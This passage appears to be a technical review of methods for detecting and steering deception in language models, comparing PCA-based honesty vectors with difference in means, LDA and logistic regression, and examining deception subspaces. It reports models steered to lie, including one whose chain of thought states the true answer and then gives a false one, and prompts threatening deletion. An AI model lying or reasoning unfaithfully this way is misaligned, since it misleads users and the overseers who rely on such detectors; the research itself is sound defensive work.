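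For steering, Wang and colleagues used the option prompt, under which the unmodified model never lied. Adding the vectors at layers 39 to 55, with a strength of 15, raised the share of lies to 40%, and another 8% of replies broke the required format. The 40% is the best result after what they describe as extensive experimentation with the strength. Their abstract calls this deception "without explicit prompts". That is true in that the prompt doesn't order the model to lie, but it does raise the possibility. In one example, the model infers from this in its chain of thought that "the user wants me to lie", and answers that Nestlé is headquartered in Mexico.

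The chain of thought is the best evidence that the vector produced lies and not just errors, because in that example it gives the correct location of the headquarters, Switzerland, before the false answer. Other examples are harder to interpret. In one, the chain of thought goes back and forth over whether a bat is a mammal and ends with a decision to be honest and say yes, but the model then answers no. Wang and colleagues interpret this as unfaithful reasoning that hides a harmful choice, but it could also be a malfunction. The questions are yes-or-no, so a model that steering had reduced to guessing would be wrong about half the time. A control with a random vector of the same size would help separate the two explanations, but the only reported comparison is with the unsteered model.

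### Role-play without a right answer

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model a profession and a secret. For example, the model played a prison guard who smuggles contraband, and a user asked why inmates were getting drugs. They told the model to stay honest in one prompt and that it could choose to lie in the other. They applied LAT to 160 such cases to extract an honesty vector, and used a different model, DeepSeek-V3, to score each reply from 0 (truthful) to 1 (deceptive).

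The average score was 0.70 when the model could choose, and 0.53 when the prompt told it to be honest. Adding the honesty vector under the first prompt lowered the score to 0.59, about two thirds of the drop produced by the honesty instruction. Subtracting it raised the score to 0.83. Movement in both directions is better evidence that the vector affects honesty than an increase in wrong answers alone, because random disruption would be unlikely to make replies more honest.

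Subtracting the vector seems to have changed the model's tone and seriousness as well as its honesty, and the judge, DeepSeek-V3, may have counted the less serious tone as deception. In one example, a contractor who ignores load-bearing requirements has to explain a sagging wall. The unsteered reply blames the foundations and sounds entirely professional. With the vector subtracted, the model jokes that the wall is "settling into its new personality" and that the builders may have accidentally removed some support beams. DeepSeek-V3 scored the joking reply 0.95 for deception and the unsteered reply 0.8, although the joking reply comes closer to admitting what happened.

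### What else differs between the prompts

LAT can show that a vector separates two prompts. This is evidence that the vector represents deception only if the prompts differ in no other way, and all of these pairs differ in other ways too.

| Prompts compared | Differences other than lying |
|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest persona | The word "dishonest"; the character the model plays; whether a true statement follows the instruction; how probable that statement is in context |
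| Threat and neutral | The mention of deletion; the words "truth" and "lie"; the phrase "Unknown by the user", which the neutral prompt omits; the length of the prompt |
| Threat and option | The mention of deletion; a reward for lying instead of a free choice |
| Honesty instruction and option, in role-play | An order instead of permission; the word "shouldn't" |

Testing on the option prompt was sensible because, like the threat prompt, it mentions lying and contains "Unknown by the user". A vector that tracked only those phrases could not separate the two prompts. But only the threat prompt contains a threat, so a vector for danger or self-preservation would pass the same test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully disentangle the influence of context on deception.

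Later studies have mostly kept explicit instructions. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, applied PCA to differences from 200 pairs of prompts that called for a truth or a lie, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the resulting vectors to score each token for lying and to steer the model. They report that steering could improve the trade-off between honesty and sales in simulated conversations with a salesperson. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) kept the original stimuli but replaced PCA with linear probes trained on 306 of the honest and dishonest persona pairs.

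Huan and colleagues chose layers 10 to 15 for their vectors partly because experiments that disabled parts of the model had shown these layers to be critical for lying. Around layers 11 and 12, the model passes information from words such as "lie" in the prompt to the template tokens just before its reply, and blocking that route disrupted the lying. The vectors therefore come from layers where the model processes the instruction to lie, which is a clue to what they contain. If a model deceives without being told to, its activations at these layers might look quite different.

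For probes trained with labels, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found near-identical scores whether or not the model actually lied under the deceptive prompt.

### The honesty vector under stress

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested these alternatives directly. They rebuilt the honesty vector of Zou and colleagues in Llama 3.3 70B and compared it with other published detectors.

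Von Klinski and colleagues' main dataset contains questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. The model answers once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. Calling these answers lies is debatable, since the model may only be acting, but the definition gives a clear standard for whether a detector identifies statements the model would normally reject.

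The honesty vector separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.921. However, every true answer came from the assistant prompt and every false one from a character prompt, so recognising the prompt would have been enough. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.824. Some of the original performance probably came from the difference in prompts, but most of it remained without that difference.

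Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

| Test | How it works | AUROC of the honesty vector |
|---|---|---|
| Persona belief | The character privately holds a false belief but is free to answer correctly | 1.000 |
| Likelihood | Earlier rounds of a game reward wrong answers, so the next wrong answer is more probable | 0.588 |
| Compliance | The wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right answer breaks it | 0.069 |

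In the compliance test, the prompt might ask for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The honest option is "(13)" and the dishonest one is "[11]". An AUROC of 0.069 means the wrong answer scored as more honest on the vector in about 93% of comparisons.

LAT's stimuli offer a simple explanation. Within a persona pair, the statement's fit with the instruction varies, while its truth does not. A true statement follows an instruction to act as an honest person but violates an instruction to act as a dishonest one. PCA could therefore find a direction for whether a reply follows the prompt, which the researchers would label honesty. Such a vector would still score over 90% on held-out persona pairs.

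But compliance can't fully explain these results. When both answers come after a flat-earther prompt, the true one goes against the prompt and is also less probable. A vector that tracked only compliance or likelihood should score below 0.5 there, but this one scored 0.824. It also made no errors on persona belief. The vector seems to respond somewhat to truth and strongly to compliance, with compliance dominating when a reply plainly breaks an explicit rule.

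The problem is not specific to PCA. Every other published detector in the comparison also fell below 0.5 on compliance, except one that points the wrong way on two of the other four tests. Von Klinski and colleagues largely fixed the problem by changing the training data. They started from a probe trained on true and false statements and added questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, so that the model could not both obey and tell the truth. The AUROC on compliance rose from 0.105 to 1.000, which they admit is unsurprising because they designed the new examples for that purpose. The AUROC on the character prompts with a shared prompt also rose, from 0.885 to 0.976, which is more telling because the character prompts were not in the training data. Similar stimuli might also help LAT, since its persona pairs currently contain no false statements.

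## How contrastive PCA compares with single-direction probes

Von Klinski and colleagues improved a lie detector mainly by changing its training examples, but the algorithm that turns examples into a direction matters too. Three common alternatives to PCA also return one direction per layer, but they use the labels "honest" and "deceptive", which PCA ignores.

### What each method optimises

Write $\bar h_D$ and $\bar h_H$ for the average deceptive and average honest activations, and $\mu = \bar h_D - \bar h_H$ for the mean shift. Difference in means takes the direction of this shift:

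$$w_{\text{means}} = \frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|}$$

The method picks the unit vector that gives the largest gap between the two groups' average scores. It doesn't account for how widely the scores spread around those averages, so the groups can still overlap a lot.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for the spread. If $\Sigma$ is the average of the two groups' covariance matrices, LDA uses the direction of $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which maximises

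$$\frac{(w \cdot \mu)^2}{w^{\top} \Sigma\, w}$$

This is the squared gap between the average scores, divided by the variance of the scores within the groups. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of the shift that lie along noisy directions. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* that difference in means is the special case where the variance is the same in every direction.

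Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, tries to predict the labels directly. With $y_i = 1$ for a deceptive activation $h_i$ and $y_i = -1$ for an honest one, it finds the weights $w$ and the threshold term $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Each term in the sum is small if the example lies well on the correct side of the threshold and large if it lies on the wrong side. The penalty $\lambda$ stops the weights from growing without limit when some direction separates the examples perfectly. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that if training starts from zero, the first step moves $w$ roughly along the mean shift. Later steps can turn $w$ far from that direction, especially with few examples.

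These methods can give very different results, as a small example shows. Suppose honest activations are normally distributed around (0, 0) and deceptive ones around (3, 3), both with a variance of 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis.

| Method | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences between unmatched pairs | (0.91, 0.41) | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.91 |
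| LDA | (0.11, 0.99) | 0.99 |

PCA's direction tilts towards the noisy axis because PCA maximizes variance, while LDA's tilts away from it because LDA divides by variance. With enough data, logistic regression would give a direction close to LDA's in this example.

### When PCA returns the mean shift

PCA and difference in means are more closely related than the table suggests. Let $d_i$ be the difference vector for pair $i$, always deceptive minus honest. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the $d_i$ average to $\mu$. Writing each one as $\mu + (d_i - \mu)$ and multiplying out gives

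$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i d_i^{\top} = C + \mu \mu^{\top}$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the differences. The cross terms vanish because the deviations from an average sum to zero. Unlike the formula for LAT's alternating signs, this identity holds even if the nuisance isn't at right angles to the shift.

PCA without centring returns the top eigenvector of this matrix, which is the unit vector $v$ that maximises $v^{\top} C v + (v \cdot \mu)^2$. LAT's alternating signs give nearly the same result because the signed differences average to almost zero, so centring changes little. If LAT first divides each difference by its length, the identity applies to the rescaled differences. When the squared length of $\mu$ is much larger than any eigenvalue of $C$, the second term dominates and $v$ is almost parallel to the mean shift $\mu$. The angle between them is roughly proportional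 to $1/\|\mu\|^2$, so doubling the shift cuts the angle to about a quarter.

Matching the pairs helps by shrinking $C$. In the example with centres at (0, 0) and (3, 3), PCA on unmatched pairs is about 21 degrees away from the mean shift. If the members of each pair shared enough to remove 90% of the variance in their differences, the gap would be less than 3 degrees. Even perfect matching would only bring PCA to the mean shift, which has an AUROC of 0.91, and not to the LDA direction, because PCA does not discount noise.

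### Pairs, labels and sample size

Difference in means, LDA and logistic regression need labels but no pairs. Pairing can still help when designing the data, because it balances topics across the two groups, but the mean shift is the same no matter how the examples are paired. LAT needs pairs, plus a few labels to choose the sign and the layer.

Honest and dishonest persona prompts act as labels, so a researcher could compute a difference in means from the same data. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, calls difference in means unsupervised, but the method still requires knowing which member of each pair expresses the concept.

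PCA has the advantage of being unaffected when some pairs are the wrong way round, because reversing a difference vector leaves $d_i d_i^{\top}$ unchanged. If someone accidentally swapped the labels in a random 30% of pairs, the mean shift would shrink to about 40% of its true length, but uncentred PCA would return the same line. This kind of error happened with exfiltration, one of Henry's concepts, where about 72% of the pairs originally had inverted labels.

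LDA needs the most data. A covariance matrix for activations with 4,096 entries contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, which a few hundred examples can't determine without regularisation. Difference in means estimates only 4,096 numbers, and LAT can work with 128 stimuli or fewer.

One can check whether a sample is large enough by splitting it in half and comparing the directions from the two halves. Henry did this for difference in means with 250 pairs per concept. The average cosine similarity between halves was about 0.97 in seven models from several families, but 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. Henry attributes the lower figure to the contrast being spread over many more dimensions in Gemma, and fits a curve to estimate how many pairs each model needs. On that estimate, a typical concept would need roughly 930 pairs in Gemma to reach a similarity of 0.95, against about 63 in GPT-2. Deception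 is one of a few concepts that converge more slowly, and would need about 1,300 to 1,500 pairs in Gemma. These figures are extrapolated from smaller samples, but the split-half test takes little compute and would work just as well for LAT.

### How well each method reads ordinary concepts

Henry ran the most controlled comparison of the four methods. It covers 17 concepts, such as sentiment, negation, urgency and deception, in six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and no chat training, for a total of 102 combinations of concept and model. Each concept has 250 sentence pairs, each with one sentence that expresses the concept and a similar one meant not to. Henry recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence, fitted each method to 200 pairs and tested it on the other 50, always at the same layer.

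Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998, LDA 0.997 and difference in means 0.965. Most of the gap between logistic regression and difference in means comes from a minority of cases. Logistic regression added 0.119 in the 22 combinations where difference in means fell below 0.95, but only 0.002 in the 54 where it reached 0.99. For concepts such as causation and authorisation, logistic regression separated the classes well, so the information was present and linearly decodable, but the mean shift missed much of it. Noise that overlaps with the shift would explain this, as in the example with centres at (0, 0) and (3, 3).

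Difference in means beat uncentred PCA by 0.0071 AUROC (95% confidence interval 0.0033 to 0.0111) at the layer just after the region where Henry's method finds the concept's direction still rotating, and it was ahead in all six models. Its lead was 0.0045 at the layer where the two groups were furthest apart. Both leads fall within the 0.01 margin that Henry set before the test for treating the methods as practically equivalent.

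As the second-moment identity predicts, the gap is larger when the two directions agree less. It averaged 0.003 where their cosine similarity was at least 0.99, 0.025 where it was between 0.90 and 0.99, and 0.139 where it was below 0.90. These figures don't match the headline result of 0.0071 or 0.0045, because weighting them by the number of cases in each group (111, 67 and 26) gives an average gap of about 0.028. The pattern is probably right, since the algebra implies it, but the size of the overall gap is less certain than the narrow confidence intervals suggest.

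The gap stayed about the same as the number of training pairs rose from 10 to 200. This suggests that it comes from a bias in what PCA optimises rather than from a noisy estimate that more data would fix.

Von Rütte and colleagues found larger differences between methods with less closely matched data. They tested concepts including humour, creativity and the appropriateness of a reply in 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models, using 512 labelled examples per concept. Logistic regression detected the concepts best. PCA did poorly at first and got worse as they included more tokens from each reply, perhaps because the extra tokens add variation unrelated to the concept.

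*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) tested LAT on two benchmarks for harmful content and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On ToxicChat, LAT scored between 0.16 and 0.32 across three models, and logistic regression between 0.61 and 0.68. On AgentHarm, LAT scored higher than logistic regression in Llama 3.1 8B (0.667 against 0.564) but much lower in Gemma-2-9B (0.034 against 0.736). A score that close to zero could come from a badly placed threshold as easily as from a bad direction, and AUROC would have distinguished between the two.

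### How well each method reads deception and truthfulness

Deception was unusually hard in Henry's data. Difference in means averaged 0.880 on it and logistic regression averaged 0.976, a gap nearly three times the average over all concepts. Deception was also the only concept on which logistic regression scored clearly below its usual level, and logistic regression did not score perfectly on it in any of the six models.

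Henry suspects that problems with the labels caused the low scores, because a probe with more weights than training examples should be able to separate the sentences. Human raters accepted only about 63% of the deception material, because the contrasting sentences tended to express the opposite of deception instead of its absence. Honesty is arguably the right contrast for a lie detector, and it should also make the sentences easier to tell apart, so it doesn't explain the low scores. The models were reading sentences about misleading people and were not deceiving anyone themselves, so the result is evidence about a concept in a text and may not carry over to lying.

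TruthGen, a benchmark of truthful and untruthful answers, is closer to the subject but shares this limitation, since other models wrote many of the answers. Beaglehole and colleagues report these F1 scores:

| Method on TruthGen | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 0.850 | 0.884 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.872 | 0.907 | 0.844 |
| Linear regression | 0.887 | 0.907 | 0.871 |
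| Asking the model | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.887 |

LAT came last of the three linear methods in every model, by modest margins, and was no better overall than asking the model to judge the answer. The researchers' own non-linear method, fitted to a single layer, scored 0.881, 0.909 and 0.881, which is hardly an improvement on linear regression.

The gap was much larger for hallucinated answers in HaluEval, another benchmark, where logistic regression in Llama 3.1 8B was 92.8% accurate and LAT 77.3%. But LAT did better when Beaglehole and colleagues used the directions they had learned from question answering to detect hallucinations in general, with 80.1% accuracy against 71.0% for logistic regression. Another detector in the same test was 67.3% accurate while catching almost no hallucinations, so logistic regression was no longer very useful.

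This matters for lie detection because a monitor will have to detect lies unlike those in its training data. But one transfer test in which one supervised method did badly isn't much evidence that unsupervised directions transfer better. Linear regression also uses labels, and it scored 78.6%, only 1.5 points below LAT.

Zou and colleagues also compared LAT with another unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives logically consistent answers about what is true. They report that LAT was far more accurate in DeBERTa, an older language model. This supports using LAT when labels are unavailable, but it doesn't show whether LAT can match a probe trained on labels.

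### Why a good detector can steer badly

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence about a direction. Its scores may correlate with the concept, adding it may change behaviour, removing it may damage performance, and restoring it afterwards may bring performance back. When they compared methods on utility, meaning how pleasant a scenario is, logistic regression classified the scenarios best, but its direction barely changed the model's behaviour.

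The example with centres at (0, 0) and (3, 3) shows how this can happen. Moving an honest activation from (0, 0) along the mean shift eventually brings it to the deceptive centre, 4.24 units away, but moving it along the LDA direction never brings it closer than 2.65 units. LDA detects deception well because it relies on the less noisy axis, but its direction leaves out most of the change along the noisier one. Beaglehole and colleagues make the same point with a diagram of two groups, where a straight shift would align one group with the other but a different direction separates them. They find it surprising that directions found by classification steer as well as they do.

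Im and Li prove a related theorem. Adding the mean shift to one group's activations brings them closer to their partners in the other group, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This is a sound reason to try the mean shift first, but the theorem only covers distances between activations, so it doesn't show that the mean shift changes the model's output more than any other vector would.

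### Steering ordinary behaviours

Im and Li then tested the methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, including refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction) and wealth-seeking. None involves deception. They added each vector at layer 13 and measured how often the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour. Difference in means was best on all seven, averaging 75% accuracy, compared with 57% for a classifier trained similarly to logistic regression and 53% for PCA on difference vectors.

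Their version of PCA is probably not LAT, though. They subtract in the same order for every pair and observe that PCA would have no variance to find if all the differences were identical. That is true only of centred PCA without LAT's alternating signs. In their plot for corrigibility, the two groups differ along a direction nearly at right angles to the PCA vector, as one would expect if centring had removed the shift between the groups.

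The stimuli may also have hurt PCA, with or without alternation. The two texts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answer letters. If the desired answer is A for some questions and B for others, every difference vector includes the difference between the two letters, in one direction or the other. Averaging cancels this letter difference, but PCA may well pick it out as the largest source of variance. PCA on the activations themselves, rather than their differences, gave almost the same average accuracy (also 53%), which fits this explanation.

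GPT-4 rated open-ended replies from 1 to 10 for each behaviour. Difference in means did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three. The average gap between adding and subtracting the vector was 1.1 points for difference in means, 1.7 for the classifier and about zero for PCA. Most of the classifier's lead comes from a 7.6-point gap on corrigibility. The vectors also had different lengths, and Im and Li didn't tune their strength in this test. PCA's lack of effect could be partly because its vector, which had a length of 1, was too weak.

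On multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer, steering with the difference-in-means vector lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. The classifier's vector raised it for all seven. A large shift that corrects wrong answers can evidently overshoot when the model already prefers the right one.

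The methods ranked differently on programming languages. Beaglehole and colleagues asked two models to restate a Python program and steered them towards JavaScript. The regression methods did better than difference in means, and PCA didn't produce a single valid translation. All the methods worked about equally well for translating between human languages.

### Steering towards truthfulness

Von Rütte and colleagues included truthfulness among their concepts. Their measure is the change in how often replies show the concept, relative to the loss of fluency. Averaging their best result for each method over the four models gives:

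| Behaviour steered | Difference in means | Logistic regression | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Quality | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Humour | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Appropriateness | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Compliance | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

PCA was the worst method for truthfulness in all four models, while the two supervised methods were about equal. Truthfulness was also the only concept for which better detectors were clearly better at steering. For the other concepts, detection accuracy had little or no relation to steering performance.

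PCA had the highest average for appropriateness and compliance, and the design of the dataset suggests why. An appropriate reply complies with a harmless request or refuses a toxic one, so the dataset mixes compliant and refusing replies to both kinds of request. The most obvious difference between any two replies is often that one complies and the other refuses. PCA would tend to find that difference regardless of the labels, and its vector made models more or less compliant no matter what the user wanted. PCA can therefore produce a strong steering vector for something other than the concept the researcher intended, and this could easily go unnoticed with a vector meant for honesty.

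These experiments didn't steer models into or out of lying, so truthfulness is the nearest available evidence.

### Whether the tests were fair to LAT

Von Rütte and colleagues left out the careful prompting that LAT relies on so that every method would receive the same data. Henry's sentence pairs and Im and Li's question pairs also lack a template prompting the model to consider the concept.

Von Rütte and colleagues' setup is fair for comparing PCA with other algorithms, but it isn't a fair test of LAT, because the first of LAT's three steps is to design a stimulus meant to make the concept the largest source of variance. Zou and colleagues lost much of their accuracy on happiness when they left out the template, and the reading vector that improved their TruthfulQA scores came from contrasting prompts. PCA can therefore steer towards truthfulness under better conditions than von Rütte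 and colleagues gave it.

But a template would probably help the other methods as well. A researcher could fit logistic regression or a difference in means to the same templated activations, and a template that made the concept dominate the variance would bring PCA's direction close to the difference in means. The omission of the template is therefore a good reason to doubt the size of LAT's deficit, but a weaker reason to expect LAT to outperform the other methods.

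### Choosing a method

For reading, logistic regression with a penalty is the best choice if the labelled examples resemble those the detector will be used on. It had the best or nearly the best results on most of the detection tests, including those on deception and truthfulness. The case for using it on new kinds of lie is much weaker, because it did poorly when Beaglehole and colleagues transferred directions between hallucination tasks. It would be sensible to test a simpler direction alongside it there.

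For steering, difference in means is the better default. It has a clear geometric justification, did best on every multiple-choice test in Im and Li's study, and matched logistic regression on truthfulness. Its vector also has a natural length, so there is less to tune. But steering with it damaged answers that were already right, which is a reason to apply it selectively.

PCA is still useful when nobody knows which member of each pair is the honest one, or when a researcher wants several components. If labels exist, it is worth computing the mean shift too and comparing the two directions. If their cosine similarity is above 0.99, the choice between them hardly matters. If it is below about 0.9, the pairs probably differ strongly in something besides honesty, which the researcher should identify before using either vector.

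## What a deception subspace is and what would show one

PCA returns as many components as a researcher asks for, so it is much easier to produce a candidate deception subspace than to show that its dimensions have anything to do with deception. This is hard to show partly because "deception is multi-dimensional" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for another.

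### Two ways to extract a subspace

The simpler way is to run LAT on a single contrast, such as honest and dishonest personas, and keep the first $k$ principal components at a layer instead of only the first. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) traces this idea to Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), who took the main directions among differences between word vectors, such as "he" minus "she", and called the span of those directions a gender subspace.

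The other way starts from several kinds of deception. One computes the mean shift $\mu_i$ for each kind $i$, places the shifts side by side as the columns of a matrix and applies singular value decomposition (SVD). The first direction it returns is the unit vector $u$ that maximises

$$\sum_i (u \cdot \mu_i)^2$$

Each later direction maximises the same sum among directions at right angles to the earlier ones. Five kinds of deception therefore give at most five directions. Scaling the shifts to equal length first is sensible, because otherwise the longest one dominates the sum.

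Suppose two kinds of lie have the shifts (4, 1) and (4, −1). The first direction is (1, 0), which accounts for 32 of the shifts' total squared length of 34, and both kinds of lie raise the score on it by 4. The second direction is (0, 1), on which one kind raises the score by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. The second direction therefore distinguishes the two kinds of lie, but it doesn't separate lies in general from honest replies.

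Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared the two constructions directly, though for languages and not lies. They gave four models the same maths problems in eleven languages. One subspace came from an SVD of the eleven average activations, which can differ from one another along at most ten directions. The other came from PCA on the differences between each version of a problem and that problem's average over all its translations, which has no such limit. To test a subspace with orthonormal basis $U$, they measured how much of the squared length of a translation difference $v$ lies inside it:

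$$\rho_U(v) = \frac{\|U^{\top} v\|^2}{\|v\|^2}$$

At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the PCA subspace captured 47.9% of the variation with 10 components and 74.0% with 100. A random subspace of 100 dimensions captured only 2.8%, but that is a weak control. PCA on ordinary activations, without language labels, is a stronger one. On a second set of problems, at the layers where the language means captured least, ten components from this unlabelled PCA captured slightly more than the language means did, with 26.5% versus 24.0% in one model and 34.6% versus 32.8% in another.

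The same measure would work well for deception. One could extract a subspace from four kinds of lie and compute the share of a fifth kind's mean shift that falls inside it. If the top components of ordinary activations capture as much of that shift, the subspace mostly reflects how activations vary in general.

### Why one contrast has only one mean shift

Honest and deceptive activations each have one average, so there is a single mean difference, $\mu$, between them. In the matrix $C + \mu\mu^{\top}$ from the comparison of PCA with difference in means, the second term contributes variance only along $\mu$, and the rest comes from $C$, the covariance of the difference vectors. If $\mu$ is large, the first principal component is close to the direction of $\mu$. The later components are orthogonal to the first and so almost orthogonal to $\mu$, which means that honest and deceptive activations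 have nearly the same average score on each of them.

If four pairs of statements give the differences (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1), and the vertical axis stands for statement length, then keeping two components after alternating the signs gives a "subspace" made of the concept and statement length. If the first two pairs were instead lies about facts and the last two were lies about feelings, the second component would reflect a real difference between kinds of lie. PCA gives the same output in both cases because the vectors are identical, so only extra labels could distinguish them.

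The order of the components doesn't help much either, because they are ranked by variance, which doesn't measure relevance to deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) keeps the first 100 components because they are easier to interpret, and explicitly does not claim the earliest ones generalise better.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tried to count the meaningful components with a permutation test. It compared the variance along each component with the variance after randomly reversing the signs of the difference vectors, and found no significant components. This isn't evidence against a deception subspace, because the test could hardly have found any. Reversing a difference vector's sign doesn't change its contribution to $C + \mu\mu^{\top}$, where $C$ is the covariance of the difference vectors and $\mu$ is their mean, so the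 randomised data has almost exactly that matrix as its covariance. PCA on the original data uses the same matrix if it doesn't centre the data, and only $C$ if it does. The original variances can therefore match or fall below the randomised ones, but they can't clearly exceed them, whatever the structure of the data. The reported figures fit this explanation, since the first component's variance was between 0.798 and 1.000 times the significance threshold in eight analyses.

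### Four claims that need different tests

Four claims about several deception directions are worth separating:

| Claim | Usual test |
|---|---|
| A detector needs many components | Train probes on the first 1, 3, 5 or more components and compare them |
| The signal survives the removal of a direction | Delete a probe's direction, train a new probe and repeat |
| Kinds of lie have different directions | Train a probe on one kind and test it on another |
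| Several directions change behaviour | Add or remove each direction while the model runs |

The worked examples below assume that scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups. If the groups' averages are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference between a random deceptive score and a random honest one has $\sqrt{2}$ times the spread of either.

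### When a detector needs many components

A linear probe on $k$ components computes the $k$ scores and adds them up with weights $a_j$. Rearranging the sum shows that this is still a score on one direction:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,(v_j \cdot h) = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j v_j\Big) \cdot h$$

AUROC can rise as components are added even when a single direction separates the groups equally well. Suppose honest and deceptive activations differ by one standard deviation on each of five orthogonal components, which vary independently within each group. Each component alone has an AUROC of 0.76, and summing the scores on two, three, four and five components raises it to 0.84, 0.89, 0.92 and 0.94. The sum of all five scores is, up to scale, the score on the single direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5, along which the groups are √5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations apart. Rotating the axes so that this direction comes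 first doesn't change the activations, but it gives the first axis an AUROC of 0.94 and each of the other four an AUROC of 0.5.

A curve of AUROC against $k$ therefore shows how well the chosen components cover the best direction, but not that there is more than one direction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* concludes that the single-direction hypothesis is decisively rejected because its first component performs poorly. Yet its ordinary probe also uses one direction and has an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the same kind of data.

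Some structures need two scores. For example, one direction might record whether the model believes a statement and another whether it asserts it. A lie is then a mismatch, with one score high and the other low. If all four combinations are equally common, honest and deceptive replies have the same average activation, and any one direction has an AUROC of 0.5. A non-linear classifier that checks whether the two scores agree would easily separate honest from deceptive replies.

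To find such a structure, one can compare the best single direction with a non-linear classifier. The method of Beaglehole and colleagues also recovers the directions involved. They train a non-linear predictor $f$ on labelled activations and compute its gradient at each training example, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would most change the prediction. They then form the matrix

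$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\, \nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

and take its top eigenvectors. A linear predictor has the same gradient everywhere, so $M$ has only one direction with a non-zero eigenvalue. The same is true of logistic regression, whose gradients differ in length but all lie along one line. For the belief-and-assertion example, an ideal predictor would be the product of the two scores, and $M$ would have two equal eigenvalues. This approach needs labels but no pairs, and Beaglehole and colleagues used as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept. Since their non-linear predictor hardly improved on linear regression in detecting untruthful answers, there is little sign that those answers require more than one direction.

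### When a signal survives the removal of a direction

Another approach is to delete the direction that a probe uses and see whether any signal is left. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced, does this repeatedly:

1. Train a linear classifier, and let $w$ be its direction, scaled to length one.
2. Replace every activation $h$ with $h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, so that all scores on $w$ become zero.
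3. Train a new classifier on the altered activations, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing.

The directions from different rounds are always orthogonal. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors with a male or female bias. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to deceptive arguments and counted between 20 and nearly 100 deception directions, depending on the model.

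The number of rounds doesn't reliably measure how many directions there are, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the variance within each group is 1 along the horizontal axis and 9 along the vertical axis, and the mean shift $\mu$ is (1, 3). The best linear probe is the LDA direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which is (1, 1/3).

| Direction removed | Best AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
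| The probe's direction, (1, 1/3) | 0.73 |
| The mean shift, (1, 3) | 0.50 |

INLP would find two deception directions here, although the groups differ by a single shift and no linear probe could separate them once that shift was removed. The first probe's direction tilts away from the noisy vertical axis, where most of the shift lies, so deleting that direction leaves much of the shift in place. The second probe adds no new information. Its direction is at a right angle to the first, but within each group the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.625. The first probe separates the groups by 1.41 standard deviations and the second by 0.625 × 1.41 = 0.88, exactly what that correlation alone would produce.

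If the variance were the same in every direction, the probe would match the mean shift and INLP would finish in one round. With LDA as the probe and unlimited data, the number of rounds equals the number of different noise levels among the principal directions in which the mean shift has a component. This holds because the directions found by round $n$ span the same space as $\Sigma^{-1}\mu, \Sigma^{-2}\mu, \dots, \Sigma^{-n}\mu$, and the signal vanishes only when that space contains $\mu$. The example has two noise levels, 1 and 9, so it takes two rounds. Real activations have a different variance along almost every principal direction, so INLP could need very many rounds to remove a single shift.

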